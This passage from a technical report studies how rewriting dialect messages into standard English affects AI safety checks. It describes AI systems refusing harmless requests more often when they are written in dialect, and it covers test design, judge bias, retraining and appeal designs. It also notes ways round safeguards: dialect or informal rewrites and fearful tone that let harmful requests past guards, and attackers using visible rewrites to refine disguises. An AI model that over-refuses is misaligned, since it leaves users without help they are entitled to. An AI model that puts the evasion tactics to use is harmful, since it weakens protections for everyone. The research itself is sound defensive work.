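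The penalty can mislead if reported alone. If a rewriter cut refusals from 4% to 1% for standard English and from 4% to 3% for dialect, the penalty would be 2 points, although dialect speakers would get fewer refusals than before. Test reports should therefore give all four refusal rates.

The original message and its neutral rewrite should be tested in separate conversations, because a chat user sends only one of them. When Kondapally and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B an African American English tweet and its standard version together, it refused to rate 11% of the pairs, with no difference between dialects. When they showed it each tweet alone, it refused far more often, and a small gap between dialects appeared.

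### How many prompts the test needs

A test should be large enough to have a good chance of detecting a penalty that exists. This chance is called power, and researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no penalty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models. Adapted to the four cells, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

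The two numbers in brackets correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power, δ is the penalty to detect, and V measures how much the results vary by chance. If every cell contains different, unrelated prompts, V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four refusal rates p:

V = 0.0196 + 0.0291 + 0.0244 + 0.0564 = 0.1295

With δ = 0.025, n comes to about 1,600 prompts in each cell, or roughly 6,500 in total.

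Pairing lowers this number because comparing each request with itself removes most of the noise that comes from the topic. A question about overdoses, for example, looks risky in all four cells. We can score each outcome 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, then apply the penalty formula to one request at a time. Most requests score 0. If 5% score +1, 2.5% score −1 and the rest score 0, the average is still 2.5 points, but V falls to 0.075 − 0.025² ≈ 0.074, and n falls to about 930 requests, each run in all four cells.

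Running each prompt several times and averaging the results can also help. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 problems. The smallest difference between two models that would count as significant is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Averaging may help less with refusals. Kondapally and colleagues found that once Llama had refused a tweet, it was more likely to refuse it again, so a second run partly repeats the first. Adding new requests is probably more useful than rerunning the same ones.

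The figure of 930 also holds only if the prompts are unrelated. If ten people write all the dialect prompts, each writer's habits affect about 93 of them. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, up to three times larger on real tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that even the standard correction leaves the standard error too small when there are few sources. The test therefore needs many writers as well as many prompts.

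Failing to find a penalty does not show that there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures unwanted changes in a model's behavior, offers two useful precautions. One is to compare two runs of the same unchanged system, which should produce no effect. The other is to decide in advance how small a difference counts as negligible. To show that its penalty was under 1 point, a company would need to test around 6,400 requests, if outcomes varied as much as in the example.

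### What to count besides refusals

The measurement must also count soft refusals. Haq and Saldías counted any reply that did not complete the task, and the same rule would work here if the person or program applying it compares the reply with the user's original request. Otherwise, a reply that fits a bad rewrite would pass even if it didn't do what the user asked.

The same formula can measure the penalty in answer quality, using average scores instead of refusal rates. Questions with a known right answer are easy to score, but a realistic test also needs requests for personal advice.

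Speakers of the variety should judge separately whether each rewrite changed the meaning. Their judgments help explain a penalty as well as detect one. In placement (b), the safety check and the chat model both receive messages rewritten into standard English. In the invented example, they refuse 6.0% of rewritten dialect messages but only 2.5% of rewritten standard ones. Removed dialect features cannot cause that difference, so the rewriter must have left some dialect in place or changed what the messages say. The speakers' judgments would show which.

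*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a method for text with no human-written standard version. The researchers translated each AAE tweet into standard English and back into AAE. They compared a model's labels for the AAE and standard versions, using only tweets whose back-translation got the same label as the original and sounded natural to AAE speakers. This filters out many translation errors, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to come from the model that assigns the labels.

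Missed warning signs can't be measured by comparing matched pairs of messages, because a calm version of a desperate message does not have the same meaning. Clinicians could instead decide what a good reply to each message must contain, such as a question about safety, and the test could count how often the system's replies include it with the rewriter off and on. These results should be kept separate from the refusal figures.

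### Why the test needs harmful prompts too

A rewriter that made every message sound innocent would score very well on harmless prompts. Running harmful requests through the same four cells would reveal the problem, because the attack success rate would rise. The dialect cells also matter, because rewriting dialect could either restore or weaken protection against harmful requests.

Comparing the rewriter with a simpler change, such as raising a classifier's threshold, would also help. If the higher threshold prevents as many false refusals and lets through no more harm, the rewriter adds only a risk of changing the user's meaning.

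### Where the dialect prompts come from

Applying grammatical rules to standard English is the cheapest way to make dialect prompts, but it can understate the penalty. Lin and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite standard English problems in AAE, and had other speakers check that the results sounded natural. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell from 59.7% on the standard versions to 52.9% on the AAE ones. The researchers then used rules to insert AAE features into the standard problems at increasing density and tested five of the models. Even at the highest density, accuracy generally fell far less than with the human versions. The exception was Phi-3-Mini, the smallest Phi model, whose accuracy fell more with the rule-based versions.

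One reason is that the rules don't cover habits of phrasing. For example, an AAE speaker might write "wrap it up" instead of telling the model to "encode" its answer. The human versions also contain conversational filler and a few typing errors, so some of the extra loss may come from how people did the rewriting task.

Rule-made dialect can also exaggerate an effect. All 17 reward models tested by Mire and colleagues scored standard English above rule-made AAE, but only six scored it above AAE written by people. The comparison is imprecise because the two sets contained different texts, but awkward rule-made sentences could easily make a penalty look larger than it is. Nobody has compared rule-made and human-written dialect on refusals, where rule-made text could overstate or understate the penalty.

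Using a language model to write the dialect introduces caricature. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models to produce interviews and tweets in AAE and compared them with real ones. In the interviews, Gemma 2 used "ain't" about three times as often as real speakers, while GPT-4o mini hardly used it at all. The invented life stories also repeatedly mentioned poverty, gangs and absent fathers. A model that converts an existing request has less opportunity to invent details, but even one added reference to drugs or violence could trigger a safety check, and the result could be mistaken for a penalty for dialect.

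AI-written dialect in a test may be denser than what most people write, and asking speakers whether it sounds right may not catch this. In the survey by Sandoval and colleagues, Black Americans rated AI-written continuations of African American English (AAE) tweets and interviews as equal to or better than the human originals, including on whether a Black American might say them. They also tended to see more AAE features in the AI versions.

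The safest source is people's own requests. An AAE speaker, a second-language writer or someone who uses a communication device could write a request as they normally would and explain what they meant. Another person would write the standard version, and the original writer would confirm that it asks for the same thing. This is slow, but the people building the test don't have to guess what a request means, as the rewriter may have to.

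### When a model is the judge

Most researchers would use a language model to judge several thousand replies, but that model may share the bias that the test is meant to find. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested were less accurate on AAE, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes evidence that language model judges favor text that is more predictable to them.

The penalty formula cancels any error that is equal in all four cells, but not an error concentrated in one cell. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of refusals in every cell, but mistakes 1% of proper answers for refusals in three of the cells and 3% in the cell for rewritten dialect. The measured penalty in the invented example would then be 4.1 points instead of 2.5.

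People can correct for this by labelling a sample of replies from each cell. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to estimate how often a judge is right and wrong, then takes those rates into account when testing a model's failure rate. If t is the share of refusals that the judge recognizes and f is the share of proper answers that it mistakes for refusals, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

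Both t and f need a separate estimate for every cell. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) likewise proposed checking a judge for consistency across dialects as well as for agreement with people. Another precaution is to show the judge the standard version of the request next to the reply in all four cells, so that it can react to dialect only if the reply contains some.

Using several judges can substantially reduce measurement error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge the safety of 141 chatbot replies. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and the wording of the judge's instructions for less than 0.5%. Adding more replies does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the judge. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by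 about half.

### Checking the rewrites with people

*Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents AUGMENT, a framework that uses language models to paraphrase test questions in five controlled ways, including into formal English and into AAE. Each paraphrase must follow the instruction, keep the meaning and sound like something a real user would write. Annotators checked 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 against these criteria. They accepted about 90% of the formal versions but only 72% and 76% of the AAE ones, so roughly a quarter of the AI-written dialect would have been unfit for the test.

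None of the three annotators had expertise in AAE, and their agreement on it was only moderate. One of the framework's automatic filters rejects a paraphrase if its perplexity is much higher than the original's. This check made the filtering of AAE less accurate, possibly because the model that computes perplexity is biased against the dialect. The filter would tend to discard the strongest dialect and keep the mildest, which would shrink any measured effect. If no paraphrase passes, AUGMENT restores the original sentence, which would shrink the effect further.

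A test of style neutralization could use the same three checks, with speakers of the variety as annotators. It should drop dialect prompts that fail, because no user would have sent them, but it must keep rewrites that fail, because such mistakes would harm users.

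## How can the penalty be reduced while keeping the protection?

The easiest way to cut false refusals is to make a safety check more lenient, but this also lets more harmful requests through. A better fix would help the check separate harmless messages from harmful ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, distinguish the two effects with signal detection theory, a method for analyzing yes-or-no decisions. If a system refuses a share H of harmful requests and a share FA of harmless ones, then

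d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the system separates the two kinds of request better, while a lower c means only that it refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models system prompts with different priorities. The average c, the threshold for refusing, was 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing. If d′, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, stays at 2.46, lowering c by that amount raises refusals of harmful requests from 75% to 82% and of harmless ones from 3.7% to 6.3%. The prompts had a much smaller effect on d′, so telling a model to be more careful or more helpful mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

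### Changing how the system uses the rewrite

Placement (a), where only the check receives the rewrite, protects the answer from a bad rewrite, but the system must still run a rewriter on every message. Kumar and colleagues note that checks based on large language models typically take 5 to 10 times as long as small classifiers, and a rewriter based on such a model could slow a fast system similarly.

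Placement (c) checks both the original and the rewrite, so it needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose, as before, that a check wrongly flags 4% of harmless originals and 3% of their rewrites. Blocking a message if either version is flagged stops 4 to 7% of harmless messages, while blocking only if both are flagged stops at most 3%. But requiring both flags can let more harmful requests through. If the check misses 10% of them in each version, blocking on either flag misses at most 10%, and requiring both misses 10 to 20%.

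The choice of rule depends heavily on the check, as Kim and colleagues' tests of image-request filters show. The table applies each rule to African American English (AAE) requests, assuming the rewriter perfectly recovers the standard English version.

| Rule | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | NSFW-T: harmful caught | OpenAI's tool: harmless flagged | OpenAI's tool: harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
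| Check the original only | 32.4% | 88.1% | 0.1% | 26.9% |
| Check the rewrite only | 15.6% | 71.6% | 0.2% | 30.0% |
| Block if either is flagged | At least 32.4% | At least 88.1% | 0.2 to 0.3% | At least 30.0% |
| Block only if both are flagged | At most 15.6% | At most 71.6% | At most 0.1% | At most 26.9% |

For NSFW-T, checking only the rewrite halves the false positives but catches 16 percentage points fewer of the harmful messages. The filter separates harmful from harmless messages almost as well on the rewrites (d′ = 1.58) as on the originals (d′ = 1.64), so rewriting has much the same effect as raising its threshold. AAE speakers would still benefit somewhat, because the filter would treat them as it already treats everyone else.

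OpenAI's tool, by contrast, misses more harm in African American English and almost never flags harmless requests, so blocking on either flag restores protection while blocking almost no additional harmless requests.

A designer therefore has to measure a check's errors on each dialect before choosing a rule. For example, NSFW-T flagged only 8.0% of harmless requests in Jamaican English, and rewriting those requests perfectly would nearly double that rate.

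A compromise is to block a message when the check flags both versions and ask the user a question when it flags only one. In the invented example, if the check flags both versions of 2% of harmless messages, the system would block those and ask about another 3%.

### Training classifiers on harmless and harmful text in every style

Making the check itself less sensitive to style would avoid the need for a rewriter. In 2020, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried this with adversarial training. Their system has three parts:

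- An encoder turns a tweet into a list of numbers.
- A classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive.
- An adversary uses the same numbers to guess whether the tweet is in AAE.

After some initial training, the adversary learns to guess the dialect, while the encoder and classifier learn to minimize

α × (classifier's error) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50%)

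The second term is smallest when the numbers contain no usable information about dialect. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on that term.

The results depended on the training data. With the Founta dataset, the false positive rate for abuse fell from 20.9% to 17.7% on AAE test tweets, and from 16.4% to 14.3% on another 20,000 AAE tweets that the researchers assumed were harmless. Overall accuracy fell by about one point. With the Davidson dataset, the false positive rate on AAE test tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%.

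Xia and colleagues attribute that failure to the test set, in which 97% of the AAE tweets were labeled toxic and only 49 were not. But the rate also rose slightly on the sample of 20,000, from 23.7% to 24.3%, so the small test set doesn't fully explain the failure. If the training tweets had similar labels, the model had very little harmless AAE to learn from. The researchers also found that removing more of the dialect information eventually made accuracy drop sharply.

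Kim and colleagues supplied the missing examples. They trained a small text filter on harmless and harmful image requests, kept the total number of requests fixed and varied the share written in five dialects:

| Share of training requests in dialect | Average gap in false positives between dialect and standard English |
|---|---|
| None | 11.5 points |
| 0.5% | 5.2 points |
| 1% | 0.1 points |
| Five-sixths (all six varieties equal) | 0.0 points |

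One percent was only about 40 requests. At 0.5%, drawing equally from every variety in each training batch reduced the gap further, to 3.0 points. A more complex method that focuses training on the worst-served group added almost nothing.

This is the most encouraging result for any of the fixes, but the test was easy. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect for both training and testing, so the filter had to handle only one model's version of each dialect. The harmless requests came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, so a filter may be able to tell them apart without detecting harm. The best filters were over 99.9% accurate, which is unlikely on real chat messages. Real speakers also vary more than GPT-5.4 does, so 40 examples would probably not be enough.

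Pinneri and Louizos trained six guard models to give every paraphrase of a chatbot reply the same score, which made verdicts that changed between paraphrases 45 to 81% less common, depending on the guard. However, the errors most relevant here increased with theatrical styles that the guards had not seen in training. The share of clearly safe replies with at least one paraphrase flagged as unsafe rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian.

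The training target may be partly responsible for the penalty. When a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, the method pulled all the scores toward the less safe group. Averaging the scores instead made the guards too lenient and less accurate.

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe HiveTraceLab's small guard model for Russian and English. They altered harmless and harmful training examples in the same eight ways, mostly with character tricks such as random capitals or the wrong keyboard layout. On one set of Russian requests, altering the text raised the share of harmless requests that the finished guard wrongly flagged from 5.3% to 13.9%, and the share of harmful requests that it missed from 4.1% to 12.3%.

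Changes to the training data repeatedly reduced one kind of error on altered text and increased the other. The guard has only 0.6 billion parameters, and the researchers could not tell whether its size or its data limited it. Character tricks are also harder to learn from than a dialect with regular grammar. Even so, this result makes it unlikely that balanced examples alone will close the gap as completely as they did for Kim and colleagues.

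### Training the chat model

The chat model's own refusals need a separate fix. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless instructions in one style. A model trained on requests for poems, for example, became more likely to answer harmful requests for poems.

Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples, reworded to match the style of the fine-tuning data. In the single-style tests, these accompanied 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

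| Fine-tuning data | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Dolly-15K (mixed real instructions) | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |

Matching the style made a large difference for poems and legal documents but a difference of less than one point for Dolly-15K, the more realistic case. SafeStyle also largely preserved the model's ability to write in the requested style.

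Xiao and colleagues tested six styles, including news stories and computer code, but no dialect. Most of these are styles a user wants for the reply rather than styles the user writes in. For harmless requests, their main results measure reply quality but not how often the model refuses, so they do not show whether SafeStyle causes false refusals.

If developers adapted SafeStyle to African American English (AAE) by adding 50 harmful AAE requests with refusals to training data that contained no other AAE, the model could learn to refuse AAE itself. SafeStyle avoids this problem because its training data also includes thousands of harmless instructions in the same style as the safety examples. A dialect version would also need many harmless dialect requests with helpful answers.

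Consistency training is a more direct approach. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt with irrelevant additions as it would to the plain prompt. This made the model less susceptible to jailbreaks. The training data are the model's own replies, so they do not go out of date. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies a newer form of the method to 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised version.

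The same method could use harmless requests paired across dialects, so that the model learns to answer the AAE version as it does the standard one. It would work poorly for distress, because frightened and calm users often need different replies.

Other fixes are less effective. Asking a rewriter to preserve the writer's voice helps only modestly, and activation steering makes labels depend less on dialect but doesn't eliminate that dependence.

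### Asking a question instead of refusing

When a check is inconclusive, the system can ask what the user means. The closest evidence comes from *Useless but Safe?*, in which Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) gave a harmless purpose to each of 398 requests that look harmful, then simulated conversations in which the user responds to an unhelpful first answer. They measured how much of the needed information each of 14 models provided.

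The first answers contained 11 to 38% of it. The total rose to 37 to 75% in conversations where the user explained the purpose at least once, and to 15 to 50% where the user only complained, rephrased the request or made small talk. An explanation raised the usefulness of the next reply to about 16 points above the model's average, while complaining or rephrasing left it 7 points below.

People who believe they have been refused unfairly may well complain before they explain their purpose, so it would help if the system asked for it. The question should be answerable in a word or two, since writing a full explanation would be a heavy burden for someone using a communication device. The simulated users wrote fluently, so the study does not show whether a model would understand an explanation in dialect or learner English equally well.

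Explanations also made harmful answers more common:

| Model | Harmful content in the first reply | Harmful content anywhere in a conversation with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Part of the increase comes from length, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to produce something harmful. Zheng and colleagues did not test users who lie about their purpose, but a liar can send the same words as an honest user, so these figures give a rough idea of what a liar could obtain. Asking a question looks fairly safe with Claude Haiku 4.5 and much less so with Qwen3-Next-80B.

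Gupta and Tanwisuth found a slightly lower d′ when the system prompt told models to ask about unclear intent (2.28) than when it stressed answering (2.46). But their scoring may be too harsh on questions, because it counts any reply to a harmful request other than a refusal as a failure, even if the model asked a question and gave no harmful information.

### A separate route for distress

When a message shows distress, a system faces two separate decisions: whether to engage with the person and whether to provide what they asked for. *Risk and Refusal*, the study of suicide disclosures, also distinguishes refusing harmful help from refusing to engage with someone who seeks support. The system can run a distress detector on the original message before any rewriting, then follow guidance from clinicians.

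*PsychoSafe* (2026) describes what a refusal on this route could contain. The model declines clearly but supportively, offers one brief step to calm the situation or help the person cope, refers them to outside help, and closes with a short supportive message. For suicide and self-harm, the design draws on established methods such as Psychological First Aid and safety planning.

The route for messages that show distress also needs different levels of response. A mental-health professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues said clinicians become more concerned if a person has a plan, the means to carry it out and a previous attempt. A chatbot could ask about these one at a time instead of giving every sad message the same crisis number. Another professional suggested letting the person choose between a phone line and a text line, which leaves them some control.

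The main drawback is false alarms. Someone who is only tired after a shift may find questions about suicide intrusive, so the first question should be a gentle one about what they meant.

### Notice, visible rewrites and appeals

Users cannot correct a mistake they don't know about, so the system should tell them when it refuses. This may matter most to people whom the system refuses often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that users may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence.

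A system can also show its interpretation and ask for confirmation. A user interviewed by Tang and colleagues proposed the wording "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" For the message about blood pressure pills, the system could ask, "Your father is dizzy today for the first time. Is that right?" The user could answer "no, always", which would restore the habitual meaning that the rewriter lost. Confirming every message would be tiresome, and some people with dyslexia or aphasia would struggle to catch errors, so the system should ask only when the two checks disagree.

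An appeal gives the user a second decision after a refusal. A stronger model or a trained person would read the original message, along with any explanation the user adds, and decide without relying on the rewrite. The appeal form should ask for the user's purpose, since Zheng and colleagues found that objections alone achieved little. Successful appeals would show the company which kinds of writing its check misjudges, although people who write slowly or expect to be ignored may appeal less. An appeal comes too late for someone with an urgent question, and it does not help when the user does not recognize a soft refusal.

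### Could attackers imitate the exempted style?

A defender can object that attackers will copy any style the system treats leniently. Such imitation is easy to automate, and Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 convert 2,216 harmful requests into each of five dialects. It can also work. Oblakov and colleagues' guard missed 30.7% of harmful requests rewritten informally. Fear was the most effective tone in Panda and Rai's experiment, so exempting frightened messages from the check would help attackers too.

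This is a strong argument against leniency that depends on style, such as a higher threshold for AAE. It is much weaker against fixes that make the system treat a request the same in every style, because attackers then gain nothing by switching styles. In the filters that Kim and colleagues retrained, the share of harmful requests caught differed by less than 0.1 points between dialect and standard English.

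| Option | What it protects | Main cost | What an imitator gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold for a dialect | Speakers of that dialect, from false refusals | Less protection | A way around the check |
| Check only the rewrite, answer the original | The user's meaning and context | A rewriter call for every message | Little, unless the rewriter makes harm look milder |
| Block only if both versions are flagged | Users whom either check misjudges | More missed harm | A second chance to pass |
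| Train on harmless and harmful text in each style | Users whose style is in the data | Collecting real examples | Little or nothing |
| Ask about purpose | Harmless users who can explain | Time, and more harmful answers | A chance to lie, worth more with some models than others |
| Separate distress route | People in distress, from being turned away | False alarms | Support, but no harmful help |
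| Visible rewrite | Users who can spot an error | Extra reading | Hints about how to disguise a request |
| Appeal | Users who notice a refusal | Delay and staff time | Another attempt, with closer review |

The distress route must never relax the rules on dangerous information, or people could exploit it by faking distress. With those rules in place, someone who pretends to be suicidal to learn a lethal dose would get a supportive refusal and a crisis number. Asking users clarifying questions or showing them the rewritten message is riskier, because attackers can use each response to improve their next attempt. Limiting retries would reduce that risk.

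Retraining has the best balance of benefit and risk, but it requires access to the model and examples from real speakers. A company that uses someone else's chat model can still retrain its own moderation classifier. If it lacks examples of a dialect, it could give the rewrite only to the classifier and ask the user a short question when the classifier judges the original and the rewrite differently. It would first need to test that this does not make it easier for harmful requests to get through.
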